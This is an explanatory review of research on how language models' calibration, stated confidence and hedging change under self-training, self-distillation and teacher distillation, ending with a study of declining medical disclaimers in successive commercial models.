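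Truncation accounts for the rest. It left the model only one possible token at 73% of steps at the start and at 90% after five rounds.

The last row only partly fits the theory. Entropy on the training questions stayed flat, as predicted, but the model became seven points underconfident on the multiple-choice test. That run had one seed, but runs with two exact samples per question showed a similar drift of −0.069 over three seeds. The average change can be nonzero even when the average gradient is zero, because the optimiser rescales gradients before applying them. A developer who monitors only the entropy of generated text could therefore miss a drift in confidence elsewhere.

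### What the remedies change

Repeated training on model-written text can cause *model collapse*, in which rare content disappears and performance eventually falls. Researchers have proposed several defences, many of them aimed at overconfidence, but have mostly judged them by accuracy or by how close the model stays to its original distribution. Sumit and colleagues tested how these defences affect confidence.

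*Truncated cross-entropy* skips tokens that the model already gives a probability above 0.9. An *entropy bonus* rewards the model for spreading probability more evenly across tokens. *Focal loss* multiplies each token's loss by $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's probability. With $\gamma = 2$, a token at 0.9 keeps 1% of its usual weight and a token at 0.5 keeps 25%. The standard defence is to mix in reference data, here by replacing half of the model's answers with answers from the datasets.

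| Method, three seeds each | AUROC | Drift | ECE, original temperature | ECE, matched entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loop | 0.704 | +0.049 | 0.090 | 0.090 |
| One pass | 0.727 | −0.017 | 0.091 | 0.080 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | 0.714 | −0.019 | 0.092 | 0.088 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.715 | 0.000 | 0.080 | 0.083 |
| Focal loss | 0.742 | −0.132 | 0.147 | 0.094 |
| Two exact samples per question | 0.742 | −0.069 | 0.112 | 0.089 |
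| Half reference answers | 0.720 | −0.190 | 0.192 | 0.074 |

Accuracy stayed between 56% and 57% throughout. A single pass, truncated cross-entropy and the entropy bonus all kept confidence close to its starting level but did not significantly improve AUROC. Focal loss and the second sample per question improved the ranking but left the model underconfident.

Reference data produced the largest drift, 19 points of underconfidence, even though raw ECE improved by 0.072. A developer who compared raw ECE before and after would conclude that the reference answers had improved calibration and would not notice that a temperature fitted to the earlier model no longer worked.

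Keeping only the more confident half of each round's answers made drift worse, at +0.046 compared with −0.003 for a random half. This agrees with the prediction that selecting confident text increases confidence, but the result comes from one seed and one selection rule.

### Recalibrating without labels

The last column of the table shows a correction that needs no answer key. *Entropy matching* sets the temperature so that the new model's average entropy on a set of unlabelled questions equals that of the calibrated original. The resulting ECE was within 0.010 of the ECE from a temperature fitted on labels for every method tested except label smoothing. Label smoothing trains a model towards softened targets, which probably changes the shape of its probabilities as well as their level.

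The same correction worked on Qwen3-8B. After the model was trained on reference answers alone, its ECE was 0.247 with the old temperature and 0.057 with the matched one. On the smaller model, combining focal loss with entropy matching kept the better ranking, with an AUROC of 0.750 compared with 0.699 for the standard loop after the same correction.

Entropy matching assumes that the successor should be as uncertain as the original. That was reasonable here because accuracy barely changed. If the successor were a weaker model distilled from a teacher, entropy matching would make it about as confident as the teacher even though it was less accurate.

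All of these effects are small, and the comparison of remedies covers one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one kind of question. Real pipelines also usually include a source of outside information, such as a filter for correct answers, and this loop had none. Sumit and colleagues did not measure stated confidence. Their prompt allowed the model to express uncertainty, but they did not count how often it did, so the experiment cannot show whether hedging words changed faster or slower than the probabilities.

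### Revising answers without retraining

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found that calibration also worsened over rounds of self-improvement in which the model's weights did not change. The model answered a question, wrote feedback on its answer and then revised it. They tested Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MMLU and took confidence from token probabilities. ECE tended to rise from round to round, and by the fifth round the models' high-confidence answers were wrong more often.

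In both studies, a model's most confident answers become less reliable as it trains on or revises its own output, but probably for different reasons. Self-training changes the model's weights, whereas self-revision only adds the earlier answer to the prompt. Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence in self-revision to a model's tendency to favour text it wrote. Their result is therefore weak evidence about successor models. It does matter for distillation if the teacher revises its answers before the student copies them, because the student may then learn from the more confident final version.

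They also tried one round of fine-tuning on a self-correction dataset before the revisions. It improved accuracy and ECE for Llama-2 but worsened both for the DeepSeek model, probably because the data better suited Llama-2, the weaker reasoner. Calibrating once, after the last revision, gave the lowest ECE in the experiments, although the paper's abstract recommends calibrating at every round. The benefit of calibrating only at the start did not last, because later revisions shifted the model's confidence again.

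### Before and after post-training

A successor also inherits whatever post-training did to its teacher. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the broadest evidence on this, with more than 650 evaluations of open models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. It samples 50 answers to each question and measures consistency as the share that have the most common meaning. For short answers, this share estimates the total probability of all phrasings of that answer.

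Base models, which have had no post-training, were well calibrated on both trivia and mathematics when they answered directly, and small models were as well calibrated as large ones. The paper explains this result using log loss. If a base model assigns 70% probability to its top answer on each of a group of questions but is right on only 60% of them, it could reduce its loss by lowering that probability. Training should already have made such an easy improvement. This explanation holds only if the model can identify these questions before it writes the first word of its reply.

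The researchers tested that condition by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's final answers from the question alone. Across five base models and three styles of answer, calibration error was low where this distribution was easy to predict. The test needs no answer key because the add-on predicts the model's answers, whether or not they are correct.

Many of the post-trained models were overconfident. The Mistral-7B version that lost its calibration had been trained with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. Unlike the two earlier stages, DPO does not use log loss, so the theory does not predict calibration after it. However, the comparison covers only one model family and includes calibration error but no measure of ranking.

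Written reasoning also disrupted calibration, even in base models, which became underconfident on mathematics. If 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 scatter over different mistakes, the most common answer is right, but its confidence, measured as the share of attempts that gave it, is only 60%. When this happens on nearly every question, accuracy is close to 100% while confidence stays far below it. Token confidence in the final answer can instead be too high, because the reasoning has largely determined that answer before the model states it. An audit of a reasoning model can therefore find too much or too little confidence, depending on whether it measures token confidence or agreement across attempts.

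### One model, three kinds of training

In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods under closer control by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps on seven benchmarks with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours answers scoring above the average of a group sampled for the same question. On classification tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label relative to the other labels. On mathematics and trivia, the model answered and was then asked whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

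| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning restores reliable confidence and that GRPO and DPO degrade it. The first claim is well supported, but the second is not, because ECE fell after all three kinds of training. They attribute the fall under GRPO and DPO to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy even if confidence stays the same. This is plausible, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points under GRPO while ECE fell by 2.8, but it would show only that these methods failed to repair calibration, not that they made it worse.

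Only DPO lowered the average AUROC, and nearly all of the drop came from one of the seven benchmarks, a set of school mathematics problems on which AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The model solved 94% of those problems, so that AUROC depends on a small number of mistakes.

Xie and colleagues blame the original model's poor calibration on the reinforcement learning it had already undergone, but they did not test the model before that stage. Stronger evidence that post-training disturbs probabilities comes from studies that compare models before and after it, such as OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and results for the Mistral family.

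### What a student inherits from its teacher

When the teacher is a different model, the student's calibration depends heavily on how much of the teacher's distribution it is trained on. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained 198-million-parameter students from scratch on ordinary web text. At each position, some students learned the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while others learned only the teacher's most likely token. The teachers' next-token predictions were well calibrated, with an ECE between 0.4% and 0.6%.

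Students trained on the teacher's full distribution were also well calibrated against the real text, while those trained only on its top choice were overconfident. Suppose "Monday" follows a certain phrase 60% of the time and "Tuesday" 40%, and the teacher's probabilities match. A student trained on the full distribution learns those probabilities. A student trained on the top choice is only ever given "Monday", so the probability it assigns to "Monday" moves towards 100%, although that prediction will be right only 60% of the time.

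Training on much more text widened the difference, as calibration error fell for students trained on the teacher's full distribution and rose for students trained on its most probable token. The second group still learned its task well, since its probabilities were well calibrated as predictions of the teacher's most probable token, and this calibration improved with more data.

In text distillation, the teacher's sampling settings determine which case applies. A teacher that samples from its full probabilities supplies "Tuesday" in 40% of the examples. One that always writes its most likely token supplies only "Monday", and top-p sampling falls in between. Two developers could therefore distil the same teacher on the same questions with different sampling settings and get students with quite different token confidence.

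Even developers with access to the full distribution have reason to truncate it, because it takes so much storage. Busbridge and colleagues calculate that storing a probability for each of the 32,168 tokens in their vocabulary takes about 129 kilobytes per position. Keeping only the top 128 tokens raised the student's loss on real text by 0.11, but adding some ordinary training on the real next token brought the loss within 0.01 of the full method. For one pair of models, the loss was 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. These figures measure how well the student predicts text, not calibration alone, but the higher loss with reverse KL is consistent with the theory that it moves probabilities away from true frequencies.

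These students learned from base models during initial training. Cui and Pei studied the more common case, in which a teacher writes one answer per question. They used biomedical questions to distill GPT-2 into a smaller model, DistilGPT2, then sampled several answers from each model and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The student's answers varied less than the teacher's, which Cui and Pei attribute to training on a single response.

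That result is less solid than it seems. In a second experiment, the answers of 20 students that shared the same teacher outputs and starting weights varied slightly more than the teacher's, though Cui and Pei consider the difference negligible. Both models are also far smaller and older than those in current use, and varied wording is not the same as uncertainty about the facts.

Extra samples helped more consistently. With five teacher answers per question instead of one, the students' answers were closer to the reference answers (average similarity of 0.353, compared with 0.319), and their variation followed the teacher's more closely ($R^2$ of 0.138, compared with 0.071). Even then, the teacher's variation didn't explain most of the variation in the students' answers.

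### Temperature drift or lost ranking?

Temperature drift is clearest in the self-training loop, where reference data caused underconfidence. A matched temperature removed most of the added calibration error, and AUROC was no lower than at the start. The underconfidence from focal loss was also mostly temperature drift.

Standard self-training caused both drift and a loss of ranking. The general rise of five points is drift, and a new temperature can lower it. The extra mistakes among the most confident answers are a loss of ranking. On questions with two options, a new temperature cannot change how answers rank by confidence. With more options it can change the ranking slightly, but without using any information about which answers are wrong.

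The original Qwen3-4B had a problem that looks like drift. Its confidence ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.829, but the probabilities were far too extreme in both directions. When Xie and colleagues sorted its trivia answers into ten groups by confidence, the top six groups all had an average confidence that rounded to 1.000, though their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. At the low end, a group with 17% accuracy had confidence close to zero. A higher temperature would pull both ends towards the middle, so it might have fixed much of the error without retraining, but the paper does not report trying one.

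The published results for the DPO-trained Mistral model and the students that saw only a teacher's top choice cover calibration but not ranking. The models' overconfidence could be drift alone, or it could also involve a loss of information. Telling these apart across a family of models would require AUROC or the accuracy of the most confident answers.

### When copying repairs the signal

Supervised fine-tuning corrected Qwen3-4B's confidence because the training data contained information the model did not have. Xie and colleagues call the method self-distillation, but only part of the training text came from the model. For the four classification benchmarks, they used the correct labels. For mathematics and trivia, they sampled the model's answers until one matched the reference, and added examples of right and wrong answers, each labeled as such.

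Training on the model's own wording preserved its skills, while training on the labels taught it how often it was right. Training on the dataset's original mathematics solutions cut accuracy on those problems from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own correct solutions raised it to 94.6%. On trivia, accuracy fell slightly, from 54.2% to 52.5%, but ECE dropped from 0.255 to 0.050 and AUROC rose to 0.908, so the improvement in confidence did not come from better answers.

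Fine-tuning also made the probabilities more useful in an application where the model looked up supporting documents only when its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup from 25% to 31% for the original model, and from 2% to 84% after fine-tuning. A developer could therefore use the threshold to control how often the fine-tuned model looked up documents. The training and test questions came from the same benchmarks, so it is unclear how well the improvement carries over to unfamiliar topics.

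Self-training without labels can also improve the ranking, though the evidence is thinner. In Sumit and colleagues' experiment, the model trained on two exact samples per question ranked its answers better than the original model. A likely reason is that two samples reveal some of the model's uncertainty. If the model gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.95 and the rest to one alternative, two samples disagree about 10% of the time. If the split is even, they disagree half the time. When the samples disagree, the model cannot become certain of both answers, so its confidence drops mainly on questions where it was already divided. Mistakes that the model makes every time produce no disagreement, so extra samples do not change its confidence in them.

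## Copying experiments: what happens to stated confidence and hedging words

A student model learns confidence wording as text, so it can keep stating the same confidence after every answer while its token probabilities change. Most experiments that track this wording use on-policy self-distillation, where one model is both student and teacher and only the teacher sees a solution. In these experiments, stated confidence usually rises and the reasoning usually contains fewer expressions of doubt, but it is less clear how much harm this does.

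### Markers, hedges and numbers

Researchers use "uncertainty" for several kinds of text with different functions. Words such as "wait", "maybe" and "perhaps" in the middle of a model's reasoning, as in "Wait, maybe I missed a case", are *reasoning markers*. In its final answer, the model may write "The total is probably 45", where "probably" is a hedge. It may then add "Confidence: 80%", which is stated confidence.

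A marker can change the answer because everything the model writes afterwards depends on it. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) cut off failed attempts at mathematics problems and inserted a short expression of doubt, such as "Wait, is that correct?", before letting the model continue. About 15% of the failed attempts then reached the right answer, more than when the model tried again from the same point without the inserted text.

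Yet markers are a poor warning of mistakes. When four reasoning models questioned a step with no visible error, their reasoning was wrong only 24% of the time on average. A marker can therefore be useful without being calibrated, but a hedge or number that comes after the answer can no longer change it, so its value depends on how well it helps the reader judge which answers to trust.

Hedges in final answers have been studied least in copying experiments, though developers can train them directly. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that samples several answers to a question, estimates the model's confidence from how often they contradict one another, and fine-tunes the model on answers hedged to match that confidence. The method is meant to change only the hedges, not the distribution of answers.

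### Copying a confidence number

Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce ran the main experiments on stated confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on multiple-choice chemistry questions and on choosing the correct call to a software tool. In every prompt, they asked the model to end its response with a confidence between 0 and 1.

The copying experiments compared two methods. In *self-distillation fine-tuning* (SDFT), developed by Shenfeld and colleagues, the teacher's prompt includes a reference answer, here with a stated confidence of 1.0. In *self-distillation policy optimisation* (SDPO), developed by Hübotter and colleagues, the prompt includes one of the model's own successful attempts, with the confidence the model stated in it. Both methods train the student on the whole reply, including the confidence number.

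| Task and model | Version | Accuracy | Mean stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, Qwen3-8B | Original | 31.0% | 89.7% | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | SDFT | 49.1% | 97.2% | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | SDPO | 80.6% | 93.5% | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Tool use, Qwen3-8B | Original | 64.7% | 97.1% | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 99.6% | 32.0 | 0.085 |
| | SDPO | 66.2% | 97.3% | 31.1 | 0.504 |
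| Chemistry, Olmo-3-7B | Original | 33.8% | 83.1% | 49.3 | 0.488 |
| | SDFT | 45.2% | 88.2% | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | SDPO | 63.0% | 94.9% | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Tool use, Olmo-3-7B | Original | 54.4% | 91.1% | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | SDFT | 67.6% | 98.1% | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | SDPO | 68.0% | 98.5% | 30.5 | 0.494 |

In Zhang and colleagues' results for the tasks the models trained on, stated confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the original models. Accuracy rose by more, so the overconfidence gap shrank in all eight. For these tasks, the results do not support the paper's conclusion that this kind of training makes overconfidence systematically worse.

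Still, larger gains in accuracy did not bring larger gains in stated confidence. On chemistry, SDFT raised Qwen's accuracy by 18 points and its stated confidence by 7.5, while SDPO raised accuracy by almost 50 points and confidence by only 3.8. If Qwen based its stated confidence on its chance of success, that confidence should have risen more under SDPO.

SDPO raised the ranking score, which gives no credit for ties, in all four settings, while SDFT raised it in two and lowered it in two. SDFT did worst with Qwen on tool use, where it cut the score from 0.396 to 0.085. AUROC, which gives ties half credit, would be only 0.54 (0.085 + 0.915/2) even if every remaining pair of answers were tied. The model was stating nearly the same confidence every time. The overconfidence gap changed only from 32.4 to 32.0 points, so a developer who tracked only the gap would have missed the drop in ranking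 score.

The test behind that result seems to have had only 68 questions, since the SDFT accuracies on tool use all match whole numbers of right answers out of 68. The collapsed score would then depend on about 22 wrong answers, and each question would be worth 1.5 points of accuracy.

### When the questions change

The evidence of harm is stronger on tasks the student did not train on. Zhang and colleagues gave chemistry questions to models trained on tool use, and tool-use tasks to models trained on chemistry. The overconfidence gap under SDFT was wider than the original model's in all four tests, although by less than a point in three. In the fourth, the gap widened by 8 points because training Olmo on tool use raised its stated confidence on chemistry from 83% to 90% while its accuracy fell from 33.8% to 32.9%.

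They also trained models on one task and then the other, which is the closest these experiments come to successive generations. After training on chemistry and then tool use, Qwen's tool-use accuracy was back at its original 64.7%. Its mean stated confidence was 99.9% and its ranking score was zero, so no right answer had higher confidence than any wrong one. After the same sequence, Olmo's ranking score was 0.349, almost the same as before any training. Repeated self-distillation can remove all the information from stated confidence, but it does not always.

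### Replacing the copied number

If the student copies the confidence number in the teacher's text, a developer can change the student's stated confidence by changing that number. Zhang and colleagues do this in *calibration-aware on-policy distillation* (CaOPD). For each training question, the student makes eight attempts without the solution, and software checks how many are right. If six are right, the method replaces the confidence with 0.75 in both the student's answer and the teacher's prompt. Training then proceeds as before, so the student still learns the reasoning from a teacher that has the solution.

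Fewer attempts worked less well. Zhang and colleagues found that students trained with one to four attempts stayed overconfident. A single attempt allows only two possible targets, 0 and 1, while eight attempts allow nine.

Adding the replacement to SDFT raised Qwen's ranking score on tool use from 0.085 to 0.555 and reduced the overconfidence gap from 32.0 points to −0.7. However, ECE was still 0.228, so large errors in both directions must have cancelled out in the average gap. On chemistry, Qwen became underconfident by 11.8 points. Accuracy stayed close to that of the same method without the replacement, or rose by up to 4.7 points.

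CaOPD also preserved more accuracy than RLCR, which puts a calibration penalty in the reward. On chemistry, Qwen reached 80.3% accuracy with CaOPD and 65.8% with RLCR, at almost the same ECE (0.141 and 0.143). Damani and colleagues had seen hardly any loss of accuracy from RLCR on HotpotQA, so the size of the loss probably depends on the task.

Results on unfamiliar tasks are mixed, although Zhang and colleagues describe what the student learns as a general skill of turning internal uncertainty into a number. When Qwen trained on tool use and answered chemistry questions, CaOPD cut ECE from 0.599 to 0.358, but the ranking score was no better than under plain SDFT (0.348 and 0.353). In the reverse test, Qwen's stated confidence averaged 95%, close to the original model's, at an accuracy of 65%. The smallest model tested, with 0.6 billion parameters, was underconfident by about 28 points, with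 an accuracy of about 58% and a mean confidence of about 30%, although Zhang and colleagues present its low confidence as an honest signal of its limits.

If a developer has no software that can check the answers, Zhang and colleagues suggest counting how many of the student's attempts agree with an answer the teacher writes with the solution in view. A student that makes the same mistake eight times then gets a target of zero. Using this method instead of checked answers raised Qwen's ECE only slightly, from 0.266 to 0.271 on chemistry and from 0.228 to 0.240 on tool use.

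In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear probe to the teacher model's activations between its reasoning and its answer, to predict whether the answer would be right. On trivia, the ECE was 0.178 for Qwen3-14B's stated confidence and 0.015 for the probe's scores. They sampled the teacher's replies, replaced each stated confidence with the probe's score, and fine-tuned the base model of the same family on the edited replies.

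This is ordinary text distillation into a model that has had no post-training, so it shows directly what a successor picks up. Training on text without the new numbers left the student nearly as badly calibrated as the teacher. Including them lowered its ECE to 0.024 on trivia and to 0.113 on other sets of factual questions, compared with 0.542 for the original model. The student's calibration therefore depended heavily on the numbers in its training text.

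The student was less calibrated when the new number was the share of the teacher's samples that were right, a target close to the one in CaOPD, rather than the probe's score. This happened even though the share was the better estimate of accuracy. Xi and colleagues suggest that the share varies in ways the model's activations do not reflect, so the student can only memorise that variation. But the probe mostly distinguishes questions the model knows from questions it does not, and its AUROC for telling right from wrong answers to the same question was only 0.65.

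Overwriting a confidence score can make it contradict the words around it. In one reply, the teacher wrongly named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first British European City of Culture, wrote that it was "not 100% sure" and gave a confidence of 85. The probe lowered the score to 66, which still fits the hedge, but a score of 35 would not fit a reply that said "definitely true". Xi and colleagues therefore used another model to rate how well the tone of each reply fitted its new score, and kept only the replies with the highest rating. A developer who skips this step could train a student whose hedges and scores contradict each other.

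### What happens to doubt inside the reasoning

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 100 mathematics problems that it usually failed, varying the amount of help in the prompt. They counted how often it used ten reasoning markers, including "wait", "hmm", "perhaps" and "maybe". The last column of the table gives the average number of markers divided by the average response length.

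| Help in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Markers per response | Markers per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| A response the model wrote with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

With the full solution, the number of markers fell about twentyfold, mostly because the responses were seven times shorter. The density of markers fell only about threefold.

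The second row suggests that knowing more does not always make a model sound surer. Having a short write-up of the solution in its prompt more than doubled the teacher's accuracy, but the teacher still used markers such as "wait" and "maybe" almost as often. Their density changed much more when the teacher had a full line of reasoning to follow.

Kim and colleagues then trained students with SDPO, using full solutions as the teacher's extra information. GPT-5.4 counted the expressions of uncertainty in the responses and found an average of 21.4 before training and 9.2 after. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the count to 24.4. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, fell by about 40% under SDPO and rose slightly under reinforcement learning.

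The training signal was especially strong on uncertainty markers. The average KL divergence between student and teacher was 0.076 across frequent tokens, but every marker was above that average, and "Hmm" reached 0.516. Asking the teacher to include as much uncertainty as possible raised the number of markers in its responses from 8.8 to 31.4. This helped only a little, and students trained this way still lost much of their accuracy.

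Kim and colleagues kept the teacher fixed at the original model in most of their runs. When they instead let it slowly follow the student's weights, responses shortened more sharply and accuracy fell further. They describe a feedback loop in which a more confident student becomes a more confident teacher. The same loop could occur more slowly in a family of models distilled from one another, though nobody in these studies tested this across separate generations.

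In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss of markers and isolated its cause more cleanly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B. When the teacher saw only the problem, the student's average accuracy on three sets of competition problems rose from 37.2% to 39.2%. When the same teacher also saw the solution, accuracy fell to 35.0%, so copying alone did not cause the drop.

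Where a model might correct itself, the teacher with the solution penalised words of reconsideration, while the teacher without it favoured them. Kaur and colleagues found that students of teachers with the solution used fewer such words, even after adjusting for length. The teacher could reason briefly and directly because the solution was in its prompt, and the student learned its brevity more reliably than its accuracy.

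### Does losing the doubt cause the loss of accuracy?

To test this, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the DeepSeek model on 800 of its own correct responses. One set of responses came from prompts with only the problem, and the other came from prompts that also included the full solution.

| Test | Original | Trained on unguided responses | Trained on solution-guided responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 54.79% | 51.04% | 20.21% |
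| AIME 2025 | 37.92% | 40.00% | 12.71% |
| AMC 2023 | 89.06% | 87.66% | 57.03% |
| MATH500 | 92.19% | 90.93% | 65.52% |

Every response in both sets was correct, so wrong answers in the training text cannot explain the difference. But the unguided responses averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. The student may have failed because it learned to stop expressing doubt, or because it learned to write much shorter responses.

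The companion study by Kim and colleagues did not give the models a solution. It told five models to reason without expressing uncertainty or doubt, collected 800 correct responses from each, and fine-tuned each model on its own correct responses. On AIME 2024, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 80.0% to 43.3% and the 7-billion-parameter version from 50.0% to 30.0%. The other three models, which had no reasoning training, also did worse, but they had solved only four or five of the 30 problems before fine-tuning. Copying from a solution cannot explain these declines, because the models had none to copy. However, the study does not fully separate the effect of expressing less doubt from the effect of making less effort, since the instruction also told the models to "proceed directly", which could discourage checking.

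In a more direct test, Kim and colleagues penalised every marker during reinforcement learning, even in correct responses. Responses became shorter and accuracy fell, though less than under SDPO. This is good evidence that suppressing the words contributes to the damage, but the harm may come from losing the rechecking that usually follows "wait" rather than the word itself.

Blocking the markers at test time supports the same conclusion. Accuracy fell by around 10% in two larger DeepSeek models, which sometimes expressed doubt in other words instead. The habit is also easy to teach. The companion study fine-tuned models on 800 public examples whose responses contain "wait" 77 times on average, and some improved by up to 2.6 times on AIME 2024. Others got much worse, mainly those that had given words like "wait" very low probabilities before fine-tuning.

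A model can use fewer markers without reasoning worse. SDPO made responses shorter and more accurate on chemistry, where the questions fall into only six types. Kim and colleagues suggest that a model can stop expressing uncertainty on familiar, repetitive problems but needs to express it on new ones. When they used SDPO to train on 128 or fewer mathematics problems, training quickly produced high scores on those problems with responses up to eight times shorter, but accuracy on unseen competition problems fell.

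*Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) provides a counterexample in reasoning tasks. Its method applies self-distillation to the model's attention. In correct responses, the student models used 12.1 markers per 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.4 under the standard method. Their responses were also shorter and more accurate. With both methods, wrong responses contained more markers than correct ones, so some of the markers that disappear may be signs of a model repeating itself without making progress.

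For checking a student's answers, the number of uncertainty markers matters less than whether they are more frequent when the student is wrong. *Hindsight-Guided Rationale Distillation for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) compares a teacher with two students. The teacher expressed uncertainty 4.09 times per response, one student 4.53 times and the other 2.12 times, although their reasoning was about equally long. The second student learned from filtered data that excluded examples in which the teacher disputed a correct diagnosis it had been shown. All three models expressed more uncertainty when they were wrong. Halving the expressed doubt did not remove its link with errors, even though the paper describes the students as copying a format without calibration.

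### Words and probabilities in the same student

Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring both signals together. They recorded the average next-token entropy over whole responses, before and after training.

| Model | Original | Reinforcement learning | SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.378 | 0.401 | 0.248 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 0.100 | 0.291 | 0.099 |

The paper concludes that self-distillation reduces both a model's internal uncertainty and its use of words that express uncertainty. The DeepSeek figures support this, but Qwen's entropy did not change. In related runs with the same Qwen model, SDPO made these words rarer, which suggests that a model can use fewer of them while its average entropy stays the same.

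Removing the markers lowers average entropy slightly on its own, because models tend to write them where many continuations are plausible. In the DeepSeek model's unguided responses, entropy averaged 1.34 at markers and 0.385 overall. At 14 markers per 1,000 tokens, deleting them all would lower the average by only about 0.014. The average actually fell by 0.130, so the probabilities of other tokens must have changed too, or the student must have stopped writing other uncertain passages.

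Entropy over a whole response is also different from confidence in the answer. A model can have little uncertainty about each token in its reasoning and still be split between two final answers, or it can explore widely and then settle on one. Kaur and colleagues use a related measure, the share of positions where the most likely token has a probability below 0.25. Showing a reasoning model the solution cut the median share from 8.3% to 3.5%. But those probabilities come from the teacher, so they describe what the student is trained towards and don't measure the student after training.

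*Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a training method that left student models with fewer tokens above 90% probability. On MATH500, these models also had the best combination of accuracy and answer-level calibration among the methods compared. A student model can therefore end up with fewer high-probability tokens without its answers becoming less well calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues measured stated confidence but not the probabilities of the answers. They argue that CaOPD leaves the probabilities in the reasoning intact, because accuracy rose just as it did under SDPO. Accuracy is a weak check on this, because token confidence drifted in Sumit and colleagues' self-training loop while accuracy hardly changed.

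None of these results compares a distilled student's stated confidence with the probability it assigned to the same answers. The nearest comparison comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained a model with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its token confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, but its stated confidence did not. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of models that carry out multi-step tasks, also finds that whether calibration carries over to smaller students is largely untested. The chemistry questions would suit such a test because each answer is a single letter. The researcher would also need to sample several answers to each question, because the model reasons before it chooses the letter.

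## Released models: what successive generations show

Most of the student models in these experiments are small research models. The successors people use are commercial releases, and outsiders often see only their text. Public evidence on several generations of these releases comes mainly from a count of disclaimers in medical answers and an exam that compares stated confidence with accuracy, neither of which includes token probabilities.

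### Disclaimers in medical answers

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often answers from models released from 2022 to 2025 included a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional. They collected 500 questions that patients commonly type into search engines, 100 each on symptoms and treatment, emergencies, drug safety, mental health and test results. They also used 500 mammograms, 500 chest X-rays and 500 images of skin conditions, each with a short question such as "What does my mammogram mean?" Between February and April 2025, they submitted each item three times to every model, old and new, through the developers' APIs.

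On the written questions, the share of answers with a disclaimer was 26.3% for 2022 models, 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the yearly averages partly reflect which makers the study covers in each year. Comparing models from the same maker is safer.

| Maker | Earlier models | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo 26.3%, GPT-4 16.5%, GPT-4 Turbo 14.7% | GPT-4.5 0% |
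| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus 7.3%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 2.5% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 1.8% |
| xAI | Grok Beta 6% | Grok 3 0% |

The rate fell for all four makers, but from very different starting points. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave so many disclaimers that it probably accounts for most of the 2024 average.

For images, Sharma and colleagues report that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% for 2023 models to 1.05% for 2025 models. Their figures for individual models do not fit the 1.05%. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave them only on skin images, at a rate of 3.1%. But Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them on 26.9% of mammograms, 26.0% of skin images and 68.8% of X-rays, where the rate for Gemini 1.5 Flash was 54.1%. A plain average over the four 2025 models is about 10%, so the rate seems to have halved.

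The habit can also change quickly between versions of a model with the same name. GPT-4o's rate on mammograms fell from 11.7% in the May 2024 version to 1.7% in the August version and zero in the November version.

### Why a disclaimer is not a hedge

Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a licensed professional and that its answer could not replace medical advice, not suggestions to see a doctor. The disclaimer "I am an AI and not qualified to give medical advice" is equally true of every answer, whereas "this is probably a harmless cyst" expresses doubt about one answer. If a later model dropped the disclaimer and added the hedge, the count would fall even though the reader would learn more.

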